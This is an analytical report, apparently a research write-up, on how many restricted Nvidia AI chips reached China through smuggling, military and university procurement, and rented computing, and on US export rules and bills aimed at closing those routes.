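Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2025, Epoch assumes roughly equal numbers of Blackwell and older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

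The estimates in the table are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's and used the same ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and their usual volume. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses Epoch's method of converting chips into H100-equivalents. If reporters in 2024 overcounted vendors, all three estimates are too high.

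Some of the shared evidence is also weak. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. These figures implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Two brokers may advertise the same stock, and sellers may list chips they have not yet obtained.

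Trade statistics are a better check, because they don't depend on what vendors tell reporters. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, since a smuggler must hide the destination from the exporting country but has less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch's Super Micro entry.

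Gaps like this can also have innocent causes. One country may record where goods were made and the other where they went next, so a server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in only one set of figures. The finding is evidence of smuggling worth billions of dollars, but it covers only one route and can't show whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1 million chips.

### Did Epoch count some chips twice?

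Epoch listed Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate flows because reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. The December 2026 indictment complicates this separation because prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted Super Micro servers for Megaspeed and its customers. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors allege in the indictment that Shao was part of the same $2.5 billion scheme.

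The same conspirators could be involved in both flows even if no server was part of both. Epoch counted a server twice only if Company-1 bought it and its chips were also among those that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find. A server that went from Company-1 straight to a Megaspeed customer in China is counted once, under Company-1. Any servers that Shao obtained through a Japanese company may be missing from the list.

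The dates also make a large overlap unlikely. Epoch assumes about 80 per cent of the missing Megaspeed chips are B200s. Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, and the B200 diversions in the first indictment began in April. Megaspeed is therefore very unlikely to have bought many of those B200s openly from Super Micro, though it could have received some through a front company.

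The locations also differ. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly bought the $2.5 billion of servers, while the chips missing from Megaspeed should have been in Malaysian data centres.

If every missing Megaspeed chip came from Company-1, the list would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. In the discounted calculation, where Megaspeed already counts for only half, the result at a 25 per cent detection rate would drop from 612,000 to about 434,000. The effect on the combined estimate of 660,000 would be smaller, because the resale side does not use Megaspeed's figures. Prosecutors could settle the question by comparing the serial numbers in Company-1's orders with those in Megaspeed's import records.

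A more serious doubt about the Megaspeed entry is whether the chips were missing at all. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, though Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the entry should be close to zero, which would lower the total about as much as a complete overlap.

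### Newer and higher figures

Nobody appears to have rerun Epoch's model with data from 2026, but other estimates from that year are higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled Nvidia hardware in China, or up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, published in November.

The computing power a gigawatt supports depends on the chip. If an eight-chip H100 server draws 10 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. An eight-chip B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 860,000 B200s, which have the computing speed of about 2 million H100s. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore near or above the top of Epoch's range, although it may include most of another year's smuggling.

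Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report relies on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips are already counted in Megaspeed's totals. If most of them are not, this one network moved more chips than all twelve entries on Epoch's list.

Even so, a new case should not raise the estimated total in proportion to its size. It adds to the number of chips allegedly smuggled, but it also means the public knows about a larger share of the smuggling, so the detection rate has to rise too. A researcher who adds the chips from every new indictment and keeps dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent will overestimate the total.

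Direct counts don't require a guess at the detection rate, but they miss many diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, counted only chips named in trade data and in six months of government documents. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible for the world market, since Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of global AI computing power, but it is also about a third of China's. Legal imports have done little to change that share. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026.

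### The missing customer

None of these totals shows who ended up with the chips. Epoch estimated only how many were diverted to China and how many reached vendors for resale. The few customers who can be identified are mostly commercial. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Chinese financing filings indicate that the AI developer Moonshot rents banned servers from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes this.

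These examples are a poor guide to the rest, because a military institute's order is less likely to come to a reporter's attention or appear in a company filing. Military users would have the equivalent of 6,600 H100s if they received 1 per cent of Epoch's median, but only 66 if they received 0.01 per cent, and the models don't show which share is more likely.

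## Finding military buyers in procurement records

Procurement records sometimes identify the final customers for smuggled chips, which estimates of smuggling do not. Chinese public bodies, including many military units, publish notices of what they want to buy and who won each contract. Many name the American model they want, since buying a restricted chip generally breaks no Chinese law. Researchers abroad collect these notices in bulk and search them.

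### The first searches

In an early search, published in 2022 as *Silicon Twist*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) narrowed about 66,000 purchase records from 2020 to 24 contracts in which PLA units and state-owned arms makers ordered AI chips. They could identify 97 chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. They found no orders for Chinese-designed high-end AI chips.

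The study is good evidence that military buyers preferred American designs in 2020. It is weaker evidence of a leak, because the performance threshold did not exist yet and many of the sales were probably legal. The 97 chips were also a mixed group that included products from Xilinx and Microsemi, which are best known for programmable chips used in radios, radars and satellites. Few of those chips resemble an A100.

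CSET also pointed out that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy their own American chips. A search like this can miss those chips because they may not appear in any military tender.

In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal used procurement records to examine a single buyer, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which the United States had put on an export blacklist in 1997. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023) reported that the academy had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The chips were fairly ordinary. TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban* mentions Intel's Xeon Gold server processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, which the academy bought from resellers and on online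 marketplaces such as Taobao. The sales were a problem because of who the buyer was, and it is hard to stop anyone from ordering a graphics card on such a marketplace.

The Journal also looked at the academy's research papers. According to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*, at least 34 papers from the previous decade mentioned American semiconductors, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven of those concerned the maintenance of nuclear weapons. The papers are rare public evidence of military use, written by the users themselves, but they do not link a particular purchase to a particular calculation.

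After October 2022, researchers concentrated on the newly banned AI chips. In April 2024, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* described purchases by universities and research institutes through Chinese resellers. One buyer was the Hubei Earthquake Administration. Reuters could not determine whether the 11 sellers, all little-known retailers, had used stock from before the latest ban. That August, C4ADS, working with the New York Times, reported finding 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips in more than 100,000 procurement documents. Some of these buyers were on the Entity List for supporting China's military.

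### What each document proves

One purchase can leave several documents, which support different steps on the ladder of proof.

| Document | What it usually contains | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Tender, or request for proposals | Specifications, quantity, sometimes the purpose | The buyer wanted the chip, or something equally fast |
| Notice of a failed tender | The reason, often too few valid bids | The buyer did not get the chip on that occasion |
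| Award notice | Winner and price, sometimes the model | A supplier promised to deliver |
| Signed contract | Model, delivery date, penalties | The supplier had a legal duty to deliver |
| Acceptance report | Result of the buyer's inspection, ideally serial numbers | The goods arrived |

Tenders usually contain the most technical detail, while awards are closer to delivery. Analysts therefore try to match the two, for instance by project number, and then look for an acceptance report. Most published findings rest on tenders and awards.

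*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a large-scale search of this kind. The researchers looked for award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using several hundred Chinese keywords such as "deep learning", "large model" and "drone swarm". They used language models to help sort the notices and extract the bidders, winners and prices, then checked a sample by hand. They found 2,857 AI-related awards, for purchases ranging from translation software to robots. The 2,090 awards that stated a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so the notices reveal only a small part of what it buys.

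### Linking buyers to the PLA and sellers to their owners

A buyer's name may show that it is military, as when the PLA's National University of Defense Technology awards a contract. Some records withhold the name. In a July 2026 review of procurement data, The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, treated a concealed name as a sign that the buyer was a sensitive state organisation, and treated an unnamed university as a likely military school. These are reasonable guesses, but an analyst should count such buyers separately from named ones.

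Reorganisations also make buyers harder to identify. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and electronic spying, has existed under that name only since April 2024. To attribute an earlier purchase to it, an analyst has to know which unit of its predecessor placed the order.

Sellers' owners are easier to hide. McFaul and colleagues used the parent organisations that companies named on their own websites, a cautious method that misses concealed owners. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, goes further by combining official registration numbers with shareholder records, managers' names and shared contact details.

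The Wire China, for example, found links between Changkuai, an Nvidia partner founded in 2023, and three other companies. Changkuai's website registration number belonged to Hygon, a chip firm on the Entity List. The same three inventors appeared on patent applications from Changkuai, Hygon's top shareholder Sugon, and Nettrix, a server maker founded by former Sugon executives. Changkuai and Nettrix also advertised their servers in almost identical words. The shared inventors are stronger evidence of a connection than a shared phone number, which might only mean that two companies used the same registration agent.

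Long chains of association are much weaker evidence of military use. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* raises a concern about Shanghai Maritime University, which wanted two A800s to control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a ship-design institute that is ultimately owned by a state arms maker. These links could all exist without the arms maker ever using the chips.

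The researchers also share data. C4ADS cites WireScreen for ownership information, and The Wire China used WireScreen's database for its July review. David Barboza co-founded both WireScreen and The Wire China. When these sources agree about who owns a supplier, their information may all come from one database entry.

### WireScreen's 540 requests

In June 2026 WireScreen published *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, based on its search of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. It reports that more than 540 of the records name an accelerator by model and that 374 companies were involved in the transactions. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

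The A100 and A800 account for nearly half of the requests. All four chips together appear in at most 322 records, so at least about 220 must name only other accelerators, which may include models that never needed a licence because of their performance. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, more than two years before the October 2022 controls, so some of the 177 records may date from before the controls. The H100 records are better evidence of demand after the ban, because the chip had barely reached the market when the controls began.

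John Costello, a former White House cyber official, wrote *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out that the records document suppliers' promises to deliver, not the final delivery. The Wire China came to the same conclusion in June. The report's title nevertheless suggests that the chips arrived, and Costello told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA.

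"Irrefutably" is too strong because the records show contract awards, not deliveries. Still, some of the chips very likely arrived. Smugglers were bringing hundreds of thousands into China, and military units kept trying to buy them for years, which they probably would not have done if suppliers had never delivered. The number that arrived is unknown and could be well below 540 if many contracts failed, or well above it, since one record can cover dozens of chips.

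Some tenders failed. Costello told the Times that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force institute that the United States blacklisted in 2019, had to relist several requests in another form after the 2022 and 2023 controls. These failures are evidence that the controls slowed the institute down. They also complicate the count, because a buyer who succeeds on the third attempt may leave three requests for one set of chips.

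The individual cases vary in quality:

- **Nanjing, late 2022.** A signals intelligence unit awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract to a telecoms design institute in Liaoning. The required deliverables included four Nvidia workstations. A workstation is a powerful desktop computer, and it may or may not contain a restricted chip.
- **Guangdong, 2022.** Another unit of what is now the Cyberspace Force chose the company Sitonholy to supply data-processing accelerators for 780,000 yuan. Sitonholy was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, which makes delivery more plausible but does not confirm it for this contract.
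- **Beijing, January 2024.** A cyber unit asked for four servers with A100 chips and required them to run hashcat, a program that recovers passwords by making huge numbers of guesses.

The Beijing request comes closest to showing a military purpose, because the unit specified the software, hashcat. Costello thought the unit most likely wanted to break into protected accounts. Security staff also use hashcat to find weak passwords in their own organisations, though four AI servers would be a lot of hardware for that. The request is evidence of how the unit intended to use the servers, but the unit may never have received them.

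The Nanjing contract shows how easily a search can miss a purchase. McFaul and colleagues treated "construction" in a project title as a sign that a contract had nothing to do with AI. That is usually right, but a search of titles alone would probably have missed the four workstations. Military units also often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so an analyst has to check the specifications as well as the server's brand.

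The largest contract in WireScreen's study was for a cluster of 474 nodes, or individual computers. The National University of Defense Technology awarded it to the distributor Digital China for 395.99 million yuan, about $55 million. Nvidia has dismissed the quantities as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", but this cluster would hold 3,792 Nvidia accelerators if each node had eight. At about $116,000 per node, the price was roughly half what smugglers agreed to pay for each AI server in the Zheng case, so the nodes may have held older chips or fewer of them, and some may have had no accelerators at all. WireScreen's announcement does not name the model.

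*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a CSET paper by McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of similar PLA requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, found in a separate collection. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which can help engineers predict how an object looks to a radar or a heat-seeking missile. It planned to use two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The purpose is unusually specific, but this request, like the others, does not show that the buyer obtained the chips. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot judge from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and that many tenders require Chinese technology.

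### Blacklisted universities

Universities tend to publish more about their purchases than military units do, so it is easier to establish that a university received chips than that a military used them. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan, that Chinese universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

Most of the contracts that C4ADS gives as examples have a stated civilian purpose. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform, and Peking University's medical campus ordered networking equipment for a hospital AI system. The Shanghai Maritime University document was a tender without a winner. The total of 56 is therefore a count of restricted chips in Chinese research, and only an unknown part of it is connected to the military.

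It is also a small part of the trade. WireScreen (2026) found 54 procurements of advanced AI hardware by Tsinghua University in Beijing alone in the seven months to May 2026. Many could involve several chips, though some were for gaming cards such as the RTX 5090. WireScreen was more careful this time and said it had not determined whether the hardware arrived.

Reuters has looked for universities with closer military ties. In March 2026 its reporter Baptista found four universities that had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips in the previous year, and two more that had only sought them. Beihang University announced that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a system with eight A100s. Both universities belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence.

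These servers may not have come from the smuggling ring around Super Micro, whose alleged shipments contained newer chips. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* notes that the A100 was on sale from 2020, so the machines may have entered China legally. Legal entry would explain how a reseller got them, but it would not make the sale to Beihang or Harbin lawful. According to The Wire China, a company in China may sell an Nvidia product to a listed university only if the product meets several conditions. The A100 fails one of them because it does not fall below the performance limits.

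By November, reports covered newer chips and more buyers. Bloomberg had already found at least seven universities with military links seeking H200s, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. CNN then counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both with known military ties, had done so in the preceding few months.

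Adding these counts together would probably count some universities more than once. CNN's figure is still stronger evidence than Bloomberg's, because a university that reports a purchase has at least chosen a supplier.

### Two H200s in Xi'an

The most closely examined record, dated 21 October 2026, covers the purchase of H200 chips by Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found it among 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The price works out at 437,350 yuan (about $61,500) per chip.

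Readers can judge that price against other purchases in the same records. A longer version of the Reuters story, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), gives several.

| Buyer | Purchase in 2026 | Total (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Server with 1 H100 | 355,000 | 355,000 |
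| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 | 80,800 |

The H200s cost 70 per cent more per chip than Shenzhen University's H100s, although both models calculate at the same speed. The H200's better memory explains some of the difference, and scarcity may explain more. The price may also include a host computer, installation or a warranty. Beihang's A800s cost more than either buyer paid for A100s, even though the A800 has slower links, so these extras probably differ between contracts.

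Only an inspection would establish that the chips were genuine. A price far below the market would be a reason to suspect fake or worn-out chips. This price is not low, but a dishonest seller can also charge full price.

The seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, apparently a local reseller, since Xi'an is the capital of Shaanxi province. Reuters could not find contact details for it. The record contains little about where the company got the chips. US rules did not allow their sale to a university on the Entity List, whether they were smuggled or imported under another company's licence.

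Chinese law requires a public buyer to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, so delivery is more likely after that announcement than after a tender alone. But Reuters published its story only three weeks after the date on the record, and the chips might not have arrived by then.

Two H200s would be useful to a small research group. Together they have 282 gigabytes of memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, such as the one the PLA laboratory wanted for its modelling, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the management school could run that model on its own premises or adapt a smaller one.

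How it would use the model is unclear. Management researchers study forecasting, supply chains and the planning of large projects, and at a university that works on aircraft and missiles, some of that research could be for the military. It could just as well be civilian, such as a study of hospital waiting times. Another department might also borrow the machine. The same university's cybersecurity school rented servers with H200s in 2026, which gives a better idea of how the university uses such chips but doesn't show how these two would be used. A research paper that named the hardware, or a grant from a military sponsor, would be much better evidence than the name on the contract.

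### Where the records mislead

Procurement records can make military purchases look larger or more certain than they are. Many tenders are for a chip that matches Nvidia's specifications, and the winner may supply another brand. Amax, an Nvidia partner, won a 3.25 million yuan contract of this sort from the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, another of the Seven Sons. Some chips are second-hand or fake, and some contracts fall through after the award.

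Reporters can also wrongly assume that an order contains Nvidia products because the supplier is an Nvidia partner. The Wire China found that 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted organisations with military ties, but not every deal involved Nvidia products. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts did. Another, Shanghai Pusai, won a 90,000 yuan contract to supply a workstation to a unit under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. At the prices in the table above, that would buy about one A100 and leave little for the rest of the workstation. Nvidia also sells many products that need no licence for ordinary Chinese customers. CSET estimated in 2023 that there were at least 27.

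Civilian work at defence universities is the hardest source of error to correct. In 2019, 26 per cent of Northwestern Polytechnical's employed graduates worked for defence contractors, as did 24 per cent of Beihang's and 13 per cent of Harbin's. These shares are high, but most graduates went elsewhere, and a Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military contracts made up only a small part of the university's work. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks comparisons with American universities have limits, because the Communist Party has a degree of control over Chinese universities that no American party has over American ones. A civilian project could also become a military one without any new purchase.

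Other errors make the PLA's purchases look too small. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified documents and concluded that they had almost certainly underestimated what the PLA buys. Public tenders probably overrepresent less sensitive work, because a unit working on nuclear weapons or codebreaking has more reason to buy secretly than one that wants to translate documents.

Buyers also react to publicity. Costello found that the PLA took about a year to adapt to the controls, partly by using new channels that obscured its role. If fewer military tenders name Nvidia in 2027, the PLA may have switched to Huawei's chips, or its units may have stopped putting the brand name in their notices.

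## Checking rented computing and civilian AI models

A military institute that rents access to American chips, or downloads an AI model that a civilian company trained on them, has no restricted chips on site for an inspector to find. Costello found that Chinese military buyers relied increasingly on intermediaries, shell firms and companies that rent out computing.

A customer who rents computing logs in to a remote server, uploads programs and data, and collects the results over the network. Providers often charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The server may be in the same city as the customer or on another continent, and its location largely determines whether anyone has broken US rules.

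### Northwestern Polytechnical's rentals

The clearest public examples of rented computing come from Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose management school bought two H200s in October 2026. Baptista found that the university also awarded five rental contracts that year. In January its cybersecurity school signed two of them, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, each covering seven months' access to servers with eight H200s. The university also rented eight A100s and eight A800s. In April one of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s.

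The price of the H200s works out as follows:

price per chip-hour = contract price ÷ (number of chips × hours)

Seven months is about 5,110 hours, so eight chips provide 40,880 chip-hours. At a total price of 441,700 yuan, each chip-hour cost 10.8 yuan, or about $1.50. Another record from 2026, for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists access to an H800 at 10 yuan per chip-hour. The H800 calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory and slower links, so a slightly lower price makes sense. Two prices are limited evidence, but they suggest that Northwestern Polytechnical paid an ordinary market rate. Its cost per hour of actual use may have been higher, because it paid for all seven months whether or not it used the chips the whole time.

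Renting was also far cheaper than buying. The management school paid 437,350 yuan for each H200, which would cover more than four and a half years of continuous rental at the cybersecurity school's rate. A university with a seven-month project therefore has a good reason to rent even if it isn't trying to conceal its work.

A provider that paid 437,350 yuan per chip would need four and a half years of rental income to recover its money, not counting electricity, and newer chips would have pushed rental prices down by then. The provider probably paid much less. It may have bought in bulk, or its servers may be outside China, where H200s are legal and cheaper.

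The contracts' stated purposes are more informative than their prices. The cybersecurity school wanted to fine-tune AI models (train finished models further on specialised data) and to do reinforcement learning (improve models by rewarding successful answers). It might be building tools for attack or defence, or teaching students to train models.

The April contract was for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, which calculate how an object bears loads and how air or water flows around it. They usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which the A100 does well and gaming cards do poorly. Because the university works on aircraft and missiles, this contract is the closest thing to weapons work in the rental records. But engineers also run these simulations for airliners and wind turbines, so to link the contract to weapons, an investigator would still need the name of the project or a paper that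 credits the rented machines.

### Where were the servers?

The suppliers were little-known Chinese technology companies, and the records contain little about where their chips came from or where the servers were.

If the H200s were in China, someone probably broke US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened licensed H200 sales on 15 January 2026, and the university awarded its contracts the same month. A supplier is unlikely to have obtained a licence, imported the chips and installed them so quickly. Even if the chips were licensed, the university would not have been allowed to use them remotely, because the licences forbid remote access by organisations on the Entity List.

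If the servers were in Malaysia, the provider may have done nothing illegal. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rental could still break the rules if it gave the customer controlled technology, or if Americans supported certain prohibited activities, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

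The A100s and A800s are harder to classify. Nvidia could sell A800s to China until October 2023, and a Chinese provider that bought some before then could probably rent them to a blacklisted university without breaking US rules, although selling the same chips to the university would have been a violation.

Someone with access to a rented server can test a claim about its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Kuala Lumpur is roughly 3,500 kilometres from Xi'an, so a round trip between them takes at least 35 milliseconds. If the server answers a computer in Xi'an within five milliseconds, it is not in Malaysia. A slow reply proves much less, because a provider can add delay or route the traffic through another country. The customer can usually also read the chips' serial numbers, and Nvidia could compare them with its sales records.

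### Chinese companies' data centres abroad

A Chinese company that wants to use American chips overseas can rent them from a foreign provider or have its own subsidiary buy them. US law has long treated renting and buying differently, even when the chips are in neighbouring data centres.

Purchases by subsidiaries have required a licence since November 2023, under a rule that covers any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most capable chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that this left exporters unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

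BIS clarified in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force. It applies under strict liability, so an exporter can violate it without knowing who the buyer's parent company is. But BIS told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia may have been able to get the best American chips for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of these chips. If that is right, the acquisitions were comparable to all the smuggling that Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025. But large internet companies would have made most of these purchases, and the claim is not evidence that any of the chips served the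 PLA.

The table sets out the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips | Licence required, but enforcement unclear from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence required |
| A Chinese company rents from a foreign provider abroad | Generally no licence | Licence required for chips in data centres that supply such customers above the threshold |
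| A Chinese company rents in the United States | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |
| A blacklisted university rents licensed H200s in China | Forbidden by the licence conditions | Forbidden by the licence conditions |

The second row may not be settled. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, so BIS may still argue that some of those arrangements were illegal.

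### How far the November rule reaches

The November rule still regulates chips rather than remote access to them. Its limit of 12 million units of total processing performance also applies to operators that start serving Chinese companies only after the chips arrive. Overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026).

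Northwestern Polytechnical's five contracts cover 16 H200s, 32 A100s and eight A800s. Together these come to about 450,000 units under the rule, less than 4 per cent of the threshold. A customer of this size would matter under the rule only as one of many at a large data centre.

BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by moving half its servers to another building. It might if the two sites operate separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding sites together to be key issues in the public comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

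The exemption for recommender systems also makes checking harder. A video company can use the same chips to recommend clips and train a language model on the same day. The change of use may require a licence, but an outsider would struggle to detect it from the building or its electricity bill.

The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, where no chip crosses a border. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that these data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that access goes to ByteDance, which founded TikTok. The group estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

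If 60,000 chips were the whole 13 per cent, total Chinese renting would be roughly 460,000 Blackwells. If those are comparable to B200s, they have the computing speed of about a million H100s. That is more than Epoch's median of 660,000 for smuggled chips, although the range for ByteDance is so wide that the total could be below 200,000 or above 3 million. Some of ByteDance's American computing may also serve TikTok's US business, of which it still owns 19.9 per cent.

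Renting may well be China's larger source of American computing power, but the military probably rents little directly from foreign data centres. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries rather than the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A missile laboratory has even more reason to worry about who can read its data. It would be safer renting from a supplier in China, as Northwestern Polytechnical may have done, or using a front company for work that reveals little.

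Data centres in the Persian Gulf will test whether licensing can keep such customers out. Freshfields names the Middle East and South-East Asia as regions where operators have been able to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The November rule restores an earlier licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS can therefore refuse chips for a Gulf data centre, or set conditions on who may use it, before the servers arrive. To judge whether those conditions work, an investigator would need a list of the operator's customers and their parent companies, and records of how much computing each customer used. A list of direct customers would not be enough, because a military institute could rent through a reseller.

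### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS require a licence for using a controlled chip over a network, just as it can for shipping one. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (*House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The legislation was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July. When BIS issued its own rule in November, Tang reported only that the House had passed the bill.

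The bill would reach further than the November rule in at least two ways. It defines remote access as use by a foreign person from somewhere other than the chip's location, which could include a customer in Beijing who rents a server in Virginia. It would also apply to a provider that is merely negligent about who uses its chips. But the bill would restrict no one until BIS decided which chips, countries and users to cover, and BIS could choose a narrow set.

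*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends broadening the definition.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports would help investigators only when a provider notices possible misuse and is willing to lose the customer.

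### When a civilian company trains the model

A military user may not need much computing power if a civilian company has already done the training. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including the PLA.

According to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China, developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024. If a PLA unit uses one of these models, developers very probably trained it on American chips. They may have bought those chips legally, because Chinese companies could buy A100s until October 2022 and A800s and H800s for a year after that.

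A model's origins can be complicated. In 2025, a PLA laboratory planned to run two models on H100s, Alibaba's Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The latter is probably a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further and released in January 2025. Meta has reported using about 7 million H100-hours to train the Llama model that DeepSeek started from.

This is about 170 times the computing in one of Northwestern Polytechnical's H200 contracts. It would cost about 76 million yuan at the university's rate, but the laboratory could get it for free. Meta did this part of the work on chips it owned legally, so even perfect enforcement of the chip controls would not have prevented it.

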